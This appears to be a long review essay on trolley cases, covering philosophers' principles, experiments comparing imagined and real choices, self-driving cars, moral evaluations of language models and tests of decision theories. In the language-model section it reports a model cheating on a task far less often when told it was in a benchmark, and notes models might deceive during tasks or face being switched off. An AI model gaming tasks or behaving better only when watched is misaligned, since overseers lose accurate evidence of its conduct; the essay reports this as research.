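For the last step, Simkulet (2013) asks in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* how the bystander could force on the worker a sacrifice that he was unwilling to make himself. If the argument works, a bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man, so there is no difference between the two cases left to explain. The trolley's driver may still turn it, because he would otherwise kill the five. Thomson compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel and runs down five people, he can't claim that he merely let them die.

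In *Character and the Trolley*, Shaver objects that doing nothing also has a serious drawback, since five people die. Thomson admits that most people think doing nothing is worse than killing the one, and they think so knowing that he has not consented. Shaver adds that if the one's lack of consent is what matters, the argument doesn't need the third option, and Thomson could simply have said that the bystander may not kill someone who has not agreed to it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that Thomson was mistaken to return to Foot's solution.

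Withdrawing a verdict is a reasonable response to the risk of overfitting, and Thomson had an argument for it besides wanting the principle to fit. But it does not solve the problem that Foot's principle faces with the driver who can press a button to topple a man off a bridge. The driver will kill the five if he doesn't press it, so the principle still requires him to. To forbid that, Foot's defenders need a further condition on how a person may kill, which the discarded principles were meant to provide.

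Philosophers have not since agreed on what the bystander may do. According to Lillehammer, Helen Frowe argues that he must turn the trolley, Peter Graham argues that he may leave it alone, and William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should not have changed her mind. All three possible answers (forbidden, optional and required) therefore have recent defenders, and a principle that fits one will conflict with the other two.

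### Powers's diagnosis

Powers attributes this failure to overfitting. A moral model, in Powers's sense, takes a plain description of a case and predicts whether an act is right or wrong. A moral law would have no exceptions and would help make acts right or wrong, but a model only has to predict well. For example, some utilitarians think the right act is whichever one actually turns out best. They can use the rule "do what you expect to turn out best" as a model because it usually identifies the right act, even though it doesn't make the act right.

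Powers's example of an overfitted model comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. That rule does not distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. A model that includes both claims fits what Kant's neighbours thought about marriage, but only by adding a clause unrelated to the rest. It gives wrong answers to new questions, such as those about women's pay and their place in public life. Powers does not suggest that Kant reasoned this way.

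Trolley theorists run the same risk whenever they add a condition to fit a new case. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of Kamm's 2022 book, many with variations of their own. Powers thinks it unlikely that every condition is correct, and notes that ethicists have no standard way to guard against this risk.

Powers's remedy is to give priority to revising a model for cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. Gettier cases do well on this test, because Powers's students can invent good ones within five minutes of learning what they are. In ethics, the rule might be "someone can harm one person to save many".

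This rule generates both Switch and Footbridge. A model that gives the right answer in Switch but implies that we should push the man off the footbridge has therefore failed on a relevant case, and we should revise it. Powers doubts that the same rule generates the Tractor cases, since we might have to add something about tractors, or about whether the man's body plays any causal role. If a model gives a bad answer in the Tractor cases, the mistake may have been applying it to them.

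The difference between the cases is less clear than this suggests. Someone who turns the trolley in a Tractor case is also harming one person to save five. The Tractor case adds a vehicle, but Footbridge also has a bridge and a push that Switch lacks. Powers gives no measure of how complex a rule may be, so a theorist could draw the line just before the first case that caused trouble. The remedy also would not have caught the error in Powers's own example, which was the verdict on unequal marriages. Such marriages were common, and a very simple rule picks them out.

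There is a further problem for anyone who wants a universal moral law, which would have to cover Footbridge and the Tractor cases alike, as Powers accepts. Consider two candidates:

| | Switch | Footbridge | First Tractor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a person's body to save others | turn | don't push | don't turn |
| Never move a person into danger to save others | turn | don't push | turn |

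Someone who only wants practical guidance can use either rule, since nobody is likely to face the tractor case. But at most one of the rules can be a law, and we can't tell which from Switch and Footbridge. Thomson and Kamm were looking for the explanation of our verdicts, so they could not ignore the tractor case.

Theorists could still give some cases less weight. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen describes how Jeff McMahan handles a case in which a careful driver is about to hit a pedestrian in a freak accident. McMahan's theory implies that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence. He finds this plausible but does not count it as a success for the theory, because most people's intuitions about the case are weak or doubtful. A theorist who treated the Tractor cases the same way would still have to say what the theory implies about them, but would not add a condition just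 to get them right.

### Are the cases too strange?

Other critics object to the whole style of argument. In 2012 Barbara Fried complained about "the intellectual hegemony of the trolley problem", meaning the habit of reasoning from stories with a few people, a few options and fixed outcomes. Most conduct that harms strangers, such as driving, instead imposes a small risk on many people. Lillehammer reports that Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless have tried to account for such conduct by counting an imposed risk as a kind of harm and stating a version of double effect for probabilities.

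Guy Crain also objects that real choices depend on experience and rarely come as a short list of options. He argues that stories full of violent death are a poor tool for everyday questions, such as whether to pass on gossip. He adds that readers fill in the anonymous characters with details from rich Western societies, which leaves other people out.

Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, reply that a fanciful case is meant to test a particular belief, not to model a decision. A clinical trial likewise improves a doctor's beliefs without resembling the doctor's conversations with patients. In one of their examples, taken from Peter Unger, Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it near a railway siding. He can save a trapped child by diverting a train, but the train would wreck the car, so he lets the child die. Nearly everyone condemns him.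 That verdict counts against the common belief that morality never demands large sacrifices for strangers, a belief that affects how people budget each month. The characters in such cases are anonymous, but a reader who pictures the surgeon as a particular film star will still think that he must not cut up his visitor.

This is a good defence of using a case as a counterexample, because a single clear verdict is enough to refute a universal claim. It is a weaker defence of building a principle from many verdicts. In an earlier paper, *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) deny that verdicts are data in the scientific sense. On their view, the surgeon's case only reveals a conflict among the reader's beliefs. But the reader can always remove such a conflict by adding an exception, so Powers's worry about ad hoc conditions applies to a set of beliefs as much as to a model.

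Kauppinen gives a different reason for using strange cases. To find out which features matter morally, we need pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, and ordinary life seldom provides them. By this standard, Switch and Footbridge are a poor pair, because they differ in whether the agent touches the man, whether he is moved and whether he is used. Kauppinen mentions a better-matched version of Footbridge in which a distant switch drops the man through a trapdoor. The two Tractor cases match even more closely, since they differ mainly in whether the man's body stops the tractor. The complicated cases that Powers distrusts are therefore better experiments in this respect, though we are probably less sure what to say about them.

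Even a perfectly matched pair of cases may not support a general principle. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. They seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Stoner and Swartwood compare this pair with one from Foot. A rescuer racing to save five people may drive past a dying man who needs help, but may not run over a man who is trapped on the road. In Foot's pair, the difference between killing and letting die matters a great deal. Shelly Kagan has argued that it is a mistake to assume that a factor that matters in one case matters in every case.

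If moral factors interact in this way, a principle drawn from one pair of cases may fail on the next pair even when every verdict is correct. That would explain much of the history of the trolley problem. It would also mean that a principle simple enough to state in a sentence or two might never fit all the cases.

### Means and side effects in medicine and war

The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is older than the trolley literature and has long been used outside it. Kauppinen traces double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who used it in the thirteenth century to explain why killing in self-defence can be permissible. Long before Foot wrote about trams, Catholic writers applied it to surgery. They allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's womb when necessary, because the surgeon foresees the death of the fetus but does not intend it, but they forbade crushing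 a child's skull during labour, even if the mother would otherwise die. Writers on war use the distinction to separate bombing an arms factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will be killed, from bombing civilians to break a country's morale.

None of these uses depends on a verdict about trolleys, so the trolley cases deserve no credit for them. Foot invented the tram case to examine a doctrine that was already used in medicine. The doctrine's failure in Loop also matters little to a surgeon. Foot's medical objections are more damaging. The gas case is set in a hospital, and Foot also considers a labour in which mother and child will both die unless a doctor kills the child. The doctrine forbids the killing because the doctor would intend the death, and Foot thinks most reasonable people would reject that result.

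The permission to redirect an existing threat more plausibly comes from the trolley cases. Kamm suggests that the same question arises when someone could divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a small town. These cases have the same structure as Switch and differ only in setting, so agreement about them adds little. Ezio di Nucci considered a less similar case during the COVID-19 pandemic. He asked whether the trolley problem could explain why a government might be permitted to lift a lockdown but not to pursue herd immunity and, Lillehammer reports, concluded that it could not.

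## Do answers to trolley cases predict how people or machines behave?

Psychologists use the trolley cases to explain people's moral judgments, and sometimes to predict how people will act. Unlike a moral principle, a theory that makes such predictions can be proved wrong by what people do when researchers stage a choice in which someone could really be hurt.

### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory grew largely out of the contrast between Switch and Footbridge. Greene thinks that people in both cases calculate that one death is better than five. But the idea of pushing a man off a bridge also sets off a strong emotional reaction, which in most people overrides the calculation. Turning a trolley is less upsetting, so in Switch people follow the calculation. Psychologists usually label answers that favour saving more people "utilitarian" and refusals "deontological",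 after the moral theories that would support them, although people can give either answer without holding any theory.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in a commentary in *Psychological Science*, list some of the evidence for the theory. People with certain injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which weaken emotional responses, are more willing than others to approve of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge. So are people with frontotemporal dementia and people with psychopathic traits. Injuries to the hippocampus have the opposite effect. These findings support the theory better than another trolley survey would, because the theory predicts which sort of damage should change which answers. Experiments on time pressure are less clear. Hurrying people should strengthen their quick reactions and make them refuse more often. Some researchers have found this, but other results are hard to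 reconcile with the theory.

Greene also applies the theory to a dilemma called Crying Baby. Enemy soldiers will kill everyone in a hiding place if they hear a baby, and the baby's parent can keep it quiet only by smothering it. People find this choice very hard. Greene attributes the difficulty to a conflict between horror at killing one's own child and the knowledge that the child will die anyway.

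### From how people judge to how they should judge

*Some Socratic Modesty* (Sackris and Dale, 2024) sets out and criticizes the moral conclusion Greene draws from the psychology. Greene argues that people refuse to push because they would have to harm someone up close, and that closeness is morally irrelevant. Greene also argues that we shouldn't trust our instincts about runaway trolleys, because evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared anyone for them. A practised driver can trust quick reactions, but a beginner who drove well on instinct would be a "cognitive miracle". Greene therefore thinks we should rely on deliberate reasoning about trolley cases, and that this reasoning favours pushing. Greene expects the same advice to help with climate change, global poverty and bioethics.

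Greene's account is probably the most developed attempt to meet Williamson's demands on anyone who dismisses a common verdict. Greene names a quick process that could mislead us, gives evidence from outside the disputed verdict that people use it, and explains how it produces that verdict. The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* add a comparison with physics, where people's intuitions are reliable for objects leaving a straight tube but not a curved one. Philosophers who look for edge cases and fine contrasts are more likely to reach cases their experience hasn't prepared them for.

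Sackris and Dale reply that Greene has to show both that turning the trolley in Switch is right and that people say so because they reason deliberately. They cite an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci, who first gave people Thomson's later version of the case, in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. When these people then considered Switch, more than 60% would not turn the trolley. Perhaps thinking harder about who must die for the rescue led them away from simply counting lives. Or perhaps they only wanted to be consistent, having just declined to sacrifice themselves. On either explanation, we can't safely assume that more reflection always leads people to favour saving the larger number.

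Greene's moral conclusion could be wrong even if the psychology is right, and so could any other ethical conclusion drawn from behaviour. Someone who sincerely judges that pushing is wrong might still push in a panic. Their judgement would have failed to predict their behaviour, but it could still be correct. And even if everyone acted exactly as they said they would, they might all be acting on a mistaken principle. The experiments below test only whether answers predict behaviour.

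### Are people who would turn the trolley more concerned for others?

According to utilitarianism, people should be willing to harm one person when doing so saves more, and should care equally about everyone's welfare. Trolley cases directly test only the willingness to harm. Guy Kahane and colleagues designed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that measures the two attitudes separately. In 2018 they reported that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were only weakly related to equal concern for everyone's welfare.

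Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022), in *Ends versus Means*, found much the same among 548 people, mostly students in Germany. Refusing to turn the trolley correlated at −0.43 with accepting harm for a greater good, but only −0.21 with impartial concern. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) The participants also divided €20 between themselves and a charity. Those with higher scores for impartial concern tended to give more, with a correlation of 0.22, but the correlation between trolley answers and giving was 0.00.

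Other researchers have linked utilitarian answers to antisocial traits, which suggests that some people turn the trolley because harming a stranger doesn't bother them much. Plunkett and Greene cite work by Paul Conway and colleagues, who found that concern for others also contributes to these answers. Both could be true, since people may give the same answer because they have an unusually strong wish to save five people or an unusually weak reluctance to kill one, and a researcher can't tell which from a single yes or no.

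### A staged choice with mice

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared answers to imagined dilemmas with a choice that seemed real. Students at Ghent University first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten imagined dilemmas. One or two weeks later, each came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter said the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. A separate group only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

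| | Real choice | Imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Did not redirect the shock | 16% | 34% |
| Odds ratio linking dilemma ratings to redirecting | 1.35 (p = 0.41) | 2.14 (p = 0.03) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings had no relation to the choice. So the ratings helped to predict what students said they would do with the mice, but there was no clear sign that they predicted what students did. Students who had approved of more sacrifices reported less doubt and discomfort about the real choice, and if they redirected the shock, they did so faster. Psychopathic traits and enjoyment of effortful thinking were both associated with utilitarian ratings of the imagined dilemmas, but neither predicted what students did with the mice.

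The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Only about 31 students left the shock where it was, too few to say much about what set them apart. The published numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the real choice, which includes both 1 (no relation) and the 2.14 found for the imagined choice. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt found no significant difference between the two odds ratios. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and say the study was too small for that comparison.

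Plunkett and Greene also reanalysed the data. The students had rated both acting and refusing in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, reasoning that the real choice was between the two. This gave an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction discards information and assumes that both ratings vary equally, which they don't. They add that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion that such dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

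The choice may also not have seemed fully real to the students. When the experimenters asked afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. But most had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

### Shocks for people

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later paper by Bostyn and other colleagues, reports two studies with human recipients and 794 participants in all. Two people working with the researchers were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock, and the participant could have a third person shocked instead. This time the shocks were real. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

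Answers to ordinary dilemmas, collected two weeks earlier, predicted these choices. The researchers call the link moderate in their abstract, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest". The link counts against the stronger reading of the mouse study, that imagined and real choices are unrelated.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn says a person's first decision didn't help the researchers predict the second. That can be true even though most people repeated their choice. If 79% of people chose one option in the first round, 79% chose that option in the second, and the two decisions were unrelated, about a third would switch by chance.

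Many participants also gave reasons that standard trolley cases rule out. Some thought two people would suffer less because they had each other for company, and others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A principle that covers only when one person may be harmed to spare two would not apply to someone deciding whose turn it is to be harmed.

*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier report covering 438 people, found that participants behaved no differently when they had to act up close than when they could act from a distance. Distance does change answers to imagined dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, a news report on separate experiments. Greene's dual-process explanation of Footbridge depends on the emotional force of harming someone up close, so one would expect distance to have some effect when the other person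 is sitting in the room. However, pressing a button on a volunteer's shoulder is far less horrifying than pushing a man to his death, and a shock that does no lasting harm may not provoke the same emotional reaction.

### Lives, lies and bonuses

Other researchers have avoided shocks by giving people control over donations or money. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and imagined trolley choices before the mouse study. In one of their experiments, people could divert meals among children in an orphanage. Bénabou and colleagues report that what people did matched the moral judgements people gave.

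Bénabou and colleagues raised the stakes to human lives. A €380 donation lets a charity in India treat five people with tuberculosis, one of whom would be expected to die without treatment. The donation would go to one state unless participants redirected it to another, where the researchers would triple it, saving three lives on average instead of one. For some participants the choice was hypothetical, and for the rest there was a 10% chance that the researchers would carry it out. They carried out 23 decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients.

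In the real version, 24% of participants refused to redirect the money, compared with 21% in the imagined version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants also answered the classic trolley question in a separate session, a week apart from this one, and their answers had a correlation of 0.50 with their choices about the money. So people's answers about trolleys predicted their decisions about medical aid quite well.

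They hardly carried over at all to other choices between good results and objectionable means. The researchers set five other tasks. In two of them, a participant could send €15 to a children's cancer charity only by doing something distasteful, which was lying to another participant in one task and submitting the statement "I support the destruction of the environment" in the other. The remaining three involved a bribe, a group vote and a rule about red lights. This table gives the share of people who put the means first in each task, and how closely that choice went with refusing to redirect the tuberculosis money:

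| Choice | Share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't turn the trolley | about 25% | 0.50 |
| Don't tell the lie | 39% | 0.16 |
| Don't submit the statement | 44% | 0.06 |
| Don't pay a bribe that would increase the donation | 20% | 0.05 |
| Vote for a donation that others have already cancelled | 32% | 0.05 |
| Obey a pointless rule about waiting at red lights | 37% | 0.03 |

The same people were quite consistent when they had to choose between their own interests and other people's, so careless answers don't explain the low correlations. How much they gave to charity, for example, predicted how they behaved in every other such game. If trolley answers came from a general principle about means and ends, such as Kant's ban on using people merely as means, they should have predicted at least some of the other choices. Only about one participant in ten favoured the better result in all six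 tasks, and almost nobody put the means before the result every time.

There are also reasons for caution about the correlation of 0.50. The tuberculosis choice appeared as an animation in which a skull slides along a track towards three figures, and a lever diverts it towards one. People may have recognized the trolley problem and repeated their answer. Foot would also probably say that moving a donation only decides whom to help, so her principle would allow helping the larger group. Someone who follows that principle could redirect the money and still refuse, as a bystander, to turn a trolley.

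Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, gave 301 participants trolley dilemmas in which other people's $1 bonuses were at stake instead of lives. The participants had answered standard trolley questions about deaths four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the fewest deaths were more likely to destroy the fewest bonuses (one-tailed p = 0.003). Those who had let the trolley kill the larger number of people were also more likely to let it destroy the larger number of bonuses (p = 0.035).

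Inattention might partly explain why the pattern of answers lasted so long. Several of Dickinson's scenarios contain no real dilemma, such as one with three bonuses on the main track and none on the side track. Someone who leaves the lever alone there may not be paying attention, and inattentive people might answer badly both times. Consistent with this, the most reliable predictor of the real choices was a short test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on it made fewer harmful choices and were more likely to minimize the losses. In the earlier, imagined dilemmas, though, they had been less likely than others to minimize deaths in every case, which doesn't fit well with the theory that careful thinking produces utilitarian answers.

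### What the dilemmas are good for

In 2014 Christopher Bauman and colleagues questioned whether the results of trolley research hold outside the laboratory (its external validity). They doubted that such artificial stories could stand in for the moral decisions people really face. Plunkett and Greene answer that the stories were never meant to. They compare a trolley case to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Psychologists can learn something from the illusion about how everyone sees, even though it doesn't predict who needs glasses. By the same reasoning, Switch and Footbridge would still reveal two competing processes if everyone said yes to one and no to the other.

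In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway similarly argues that dilemmas can't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians but can help researchers study how moral judgement works. Kahane responds that the moral dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley-style stories.

The comparison with the illusion is a good answer to anyone who treats the dilemmas as a personality test, and it answers most of the challenge from the mouse study. But evidence about conduct can still count against dual-process theory. If the theory describes how people think when they face a choice, and not only when they read about one, the contrast between acting up close and acting at a distance should also appear in real decisions. It did not appear in the study of 438 people, which tested for it. Bostyn and Roets also note that comparing real and imagined versions of one dilemma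 uses the same method as comparing Switch with Footbridge. In their comparison, the seemingly real situation produced fewer refusals, although it should have stirred more emotion.

### Self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars can program in advance how a car responds to an emergency, so trolley cases are used here to find out what people want cars to do, rather than to predict what cars will do. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT that asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By 2018 it had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents generally preferred to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

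Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, say the Moral Machine survey was meant to start a public discussion about a conflict. Cars should arguably save as many lives as possible, but people don't want to buy one that might sacrifice its passengers. This is another gap between judgement and conduct, and a survey only about whom a car should spare will not reveal it. Furey and Hill think the project makes the problem worse by discouraging people from accepting self-driving cars.

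The Moral Machine's huge sample also can't show that the majority is right, since most people may share the same misleading reaction. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs argues that the lesson for engineers depends on the solution to the original trolley problem. If we judge Switch and Footbridge differently because of a morally relevant difference between them, our verdicts could supply principles for cars. Königs finds it more plausible that we don't, in which case designers should give less weight to verdicts about particular crashes and more to general moral judgements.

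Driving also involves risks instead of certain deaths, and this can reverse the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can brake in its lane, with a 5% chance of killing five pedestrians, or swerve, with a 30% chance of killing one cyclist. Expected deaths are then

braking: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25

swerving: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

and the car should brake if it is to minimize them, although most people would divert a trolley from five people to one. If the risk to the pedestrians is 7%, braking has 0.35 expected deaths and swerving becomes the better choice. The decision depends on estimates that trolley cases leave out by design.

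The cases are still somewhat useful. Minimizing expected deaths is a moral rule, and Switch tests its assumption that numbers should count when nothing else differs much. But with the 7% figure, the rule exposes a cyclist to a 30% risk to spare each pedestrian a much smaller one. One could reasonably object to concentrating so much danger on one person. Switch can't help settle that objection, because each choice in it makes certain who lives and who dies.

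### Language models

Companies now use language models to give moral advice and to act on people's behalf, and researchers often test the models' ethics with dilemmas. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate how well language models handle moral questions. These are some of the features they counted:

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers |
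|---|---|
| Asks for a verdict | 68 |
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compares verdicts with a "ground truth" | 52 |
| Uses artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Asks the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Checks for consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Uses simple cases, such as trolley problems | 17 |
| Uses cases found in real life | 14 |
| Checks whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
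| Lets the model make choices in a changing situation | 2 |

One of the papers used more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. A set that large can show whether a model's answers depend on irrelevant details, but all the variants share the same structure. The tuberculosis experiment suggests that they may reveal little about other kinds of choice, since people's answers carried over to a choice with the same structure but hardly at all to lying or bribery. We would need to test models on different kinds of choice before concluding that they are more consistent than people in this respect.

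Scoring a model against a ground truth requires deciding which verdicts are wrong. These papers usually take their reference answers from experts or crowds of paid workers. But the trolley cases have no settled answer, because philosophers still disagree about what the bystander may do. A model that loses marks for refusing to divert the trolley has only disagreed with a majority. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept, as only ten of the papers did.

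Even a model with faultless verdicts might behave badly. Snoswell and colleagues say that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them, and that current models understand morality much better than they behave. They see this as an opportunity because developers could use a model's good judgement to train better conduct. But the gap also limits one of their proposals, to assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts, because a model could presumably write an excellent argument against deceiving people and then deceive someone during a task.

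A written dilemma also makes the model's task easier by stating who is in danger, what the options are and what each will lead to, and leaving out nearly everything else. An assistant sorting through a company's email has to notice for itself that a message raises a moral question. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and left them to pick out what mattered morally. All but eight set problems from a human point of view, so they provide little evidence about choices only an AI system would face, such as whether to let someone switch it off.

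## How can one test whether a theory will hold beyond its puzzle?

Nearly all the studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed asked language models for verdicts on a fixed set of cases. Collecting more verdicts is an obvious way to test a theory too, but there are other ways. Theorists can

1. vary details of the puzzle that should make no difference,
2. apply the theory to held-out cases that somebody else wrote,
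3. look for an argument that does not mention the puzzle,
4. calculate the theory's results across a whole class of simple models, and
5. run agents that follow the theory and see how well they do.

### Varying details that shouldn't matter

Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce that has no boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist who is very good at predicting your choices offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept.

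The payoffs match the original, so CDT recommends accepting, while EDT and FDT recommend refusing. All three theories pass the test, but a reader might fail it, because refusing a banknote on account of last Friday's deposit may look sillier than leaving a box behind. If someone would take one box but accept the banknote, their verdicts depend on how the problem is described, and a theory that matched both verdicts would be fitting an irrelevant detail. A theory can also fail the test, as Benchmark Theory did when its recommendation changed because Schwarz added a bad third option.

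Theorists first have to decide which details are irrelevant, and the answer may depend on the theory. Letting the chooser see into both boxes changes EDT's advice but not FDT's. The test is most convincing when a theory's own defenders would have called the changed detail irrelevant.

Researchers can run this test on an AI model by adding one sentence to its instructions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post that its author calls tentative, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. A developer who always included that line would have badly overestimated how honest Fable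 5.2 was.

### Cases written by somebody else

Psychologists who study gambles can set aside a thousand problems and test their theories on those. Philosophers have only a handful of standard cases about predictors, and anyone who builds a theory for such cases already knows them. Even someone who promised to ignore Newcomb's problem while working on a theory would probably drop any early idea that gave an answer to it they disliked.

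The nearest substitute is to count only cases that appeared after the theory. CDT had taken shape by 1981 and Egan published the psychopath button in 2007, so nobody could have fitted the original theory to it. But Egan was looking for a counterexample, and a theory's record on such cases depends partly on how hard its critics have searched. Case-writers could reduce this bias by working without knowing which theory is being tested, or by using a simple rule to generate cases, as Powers suggests. It would also help if someone other than the theory's author worked out what it implies. FDT's advice about the button depends on how one draws the diagram, so an author who knows the popular verdict can draw the diagram that yields it.

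A large stock of new questions would ease the shortage of cases. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) compiled one to test language models on Newcomb-like problems, in which, for example, someone predicts the chooser or reasons much as the chooser does. Some of the questions are capability questions, whose answers decision theorists agree on, such as what EDT recommends in a situation. Others are attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree, such as whether to take one box. The dataset therefore measures how well a model understands the theories and which one it leans towards, but not which theory is correct.

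Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models leaned further towards EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This trend is not clear support for EDT, because decision theorists favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opposite answer, far more strongly than other philosophers do. Models and specialists may both have absorbed whatever view was common in what they read. EDT and FDT also agree on many of these problems, so an answer counted as EDT could equally be a sign of FDT.

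Kundu and colleagues studied choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine almost never cooperated. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, with most of the change coming by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and tended to reason that it could not control a separate player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

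The researchers took only ten samples of each choice, so the percentages are rough. Some models cooperated less when the score described differences instead of similarities, and what the score measured hardly mattered. Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that were random noise. Anyone who inferred a model's decision theory from one wording of the prisoner's dilemma could easily be wrong about how it would behave under another.

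### Arguments that leave the puzzle out

CDT and EDT agree about most ordinary choices, so in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* Horwich looks for other ways to decide between them. He rejects CDT partly because it is more complex, adding causal hypotheses to the probabilities and utilities that EDT uses.

This argument doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about the boxes, but simplicity matters little if the simpler theory leaves out something useful. Vassend's example of the frozen computer suggests that people need causal hypotheses to explain some ordinary choices.

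Jeffrey used ratifiability to repair EDT after Newcomb's problem, but it corresponds closely to an idea from game theory, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. If two players have the same options and payoffs and follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing alone. Game theorists developed that idea for problems without predictors, which is some reason to think that ratifiability holds beyond Newcomb's problem.

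It doesn't follow that rational people always make ratifiable choices, or that ratifiable choices are good ones. In a game from the same paper, you and another player each get 2 if you both choose A, 1 if you both choose B, and 0 if you choose differently. If the other player follows the same policy as you, always choosing B is ratifiable, although always choosing A would give you twice as much.

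A useful check on such an argument is whether its supporters would still accept its premises if they led to the opposite verdict. Game theorists, for example, would have kept the Nash equilibrium whatever it implied about Newcomb's problem.

### Whole classes of models

A single thought experiment can make a theory look good by accident. A result that holds for every problem of some kind cannot depend on the numbers or setting of one story, but theorists can prove such results only about theories they have stated exactly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* criticizes philosophers' tendency to use causal diagrams as informal aids. It proposes stating the theories in structural equation models, which statisticians already use. In these models, each quantity is a function of its causes and some random variation, and one need not assume a particular shape for the function.

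Kundu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for players who treat their own choices as evidence about similar players. It covers all symmetric games, where every player has the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone follows the same strategy and one player considers switching. The player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. A strategy is stable if the player therefore expects no gain from any switch. When b is 0, stable strategies are Nash equilibria. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and each should follow the strategy that is best if everyone follows it.

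In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, two players who both leave the $1,000 get $1,000,000 each. A player who considers taking it expects

(1 − b) × 1,001,000 + b × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000b

This is less than $1,000,000 whenever b is above 0.001, and leaving the money is then stable. The general theorem says that in a symmetric game with n players, any stable strategy pays each of them at least

best payoff from a shared strategy − R × (1 − b^(n − 1))

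where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. If b is 0.95, two players fall short of the best shared result by at most 5% of R. With ten players, the possible shortfall grows to 37%.

The theorem therefore predicts that this way of reasoning may stop working well in large groups, and the language models also had much more trouble cooperating in games with more than two players. But the theorem doesn't cover games in which the players have different options, and it assumes that the players estimate b correctly. It also won't persuade causal decision theorists, who reject this way of reasoning.

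### Running agents that follow the theory

Preston Greene wants decision theorists to work more like scientists testing a medicine. They would describe a problem in full, imagine a version of it in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, and work out which agents do best on average. These would still be thought experiments, but theorists would use the results, rather than intuitions or axioms, to choose between theories.

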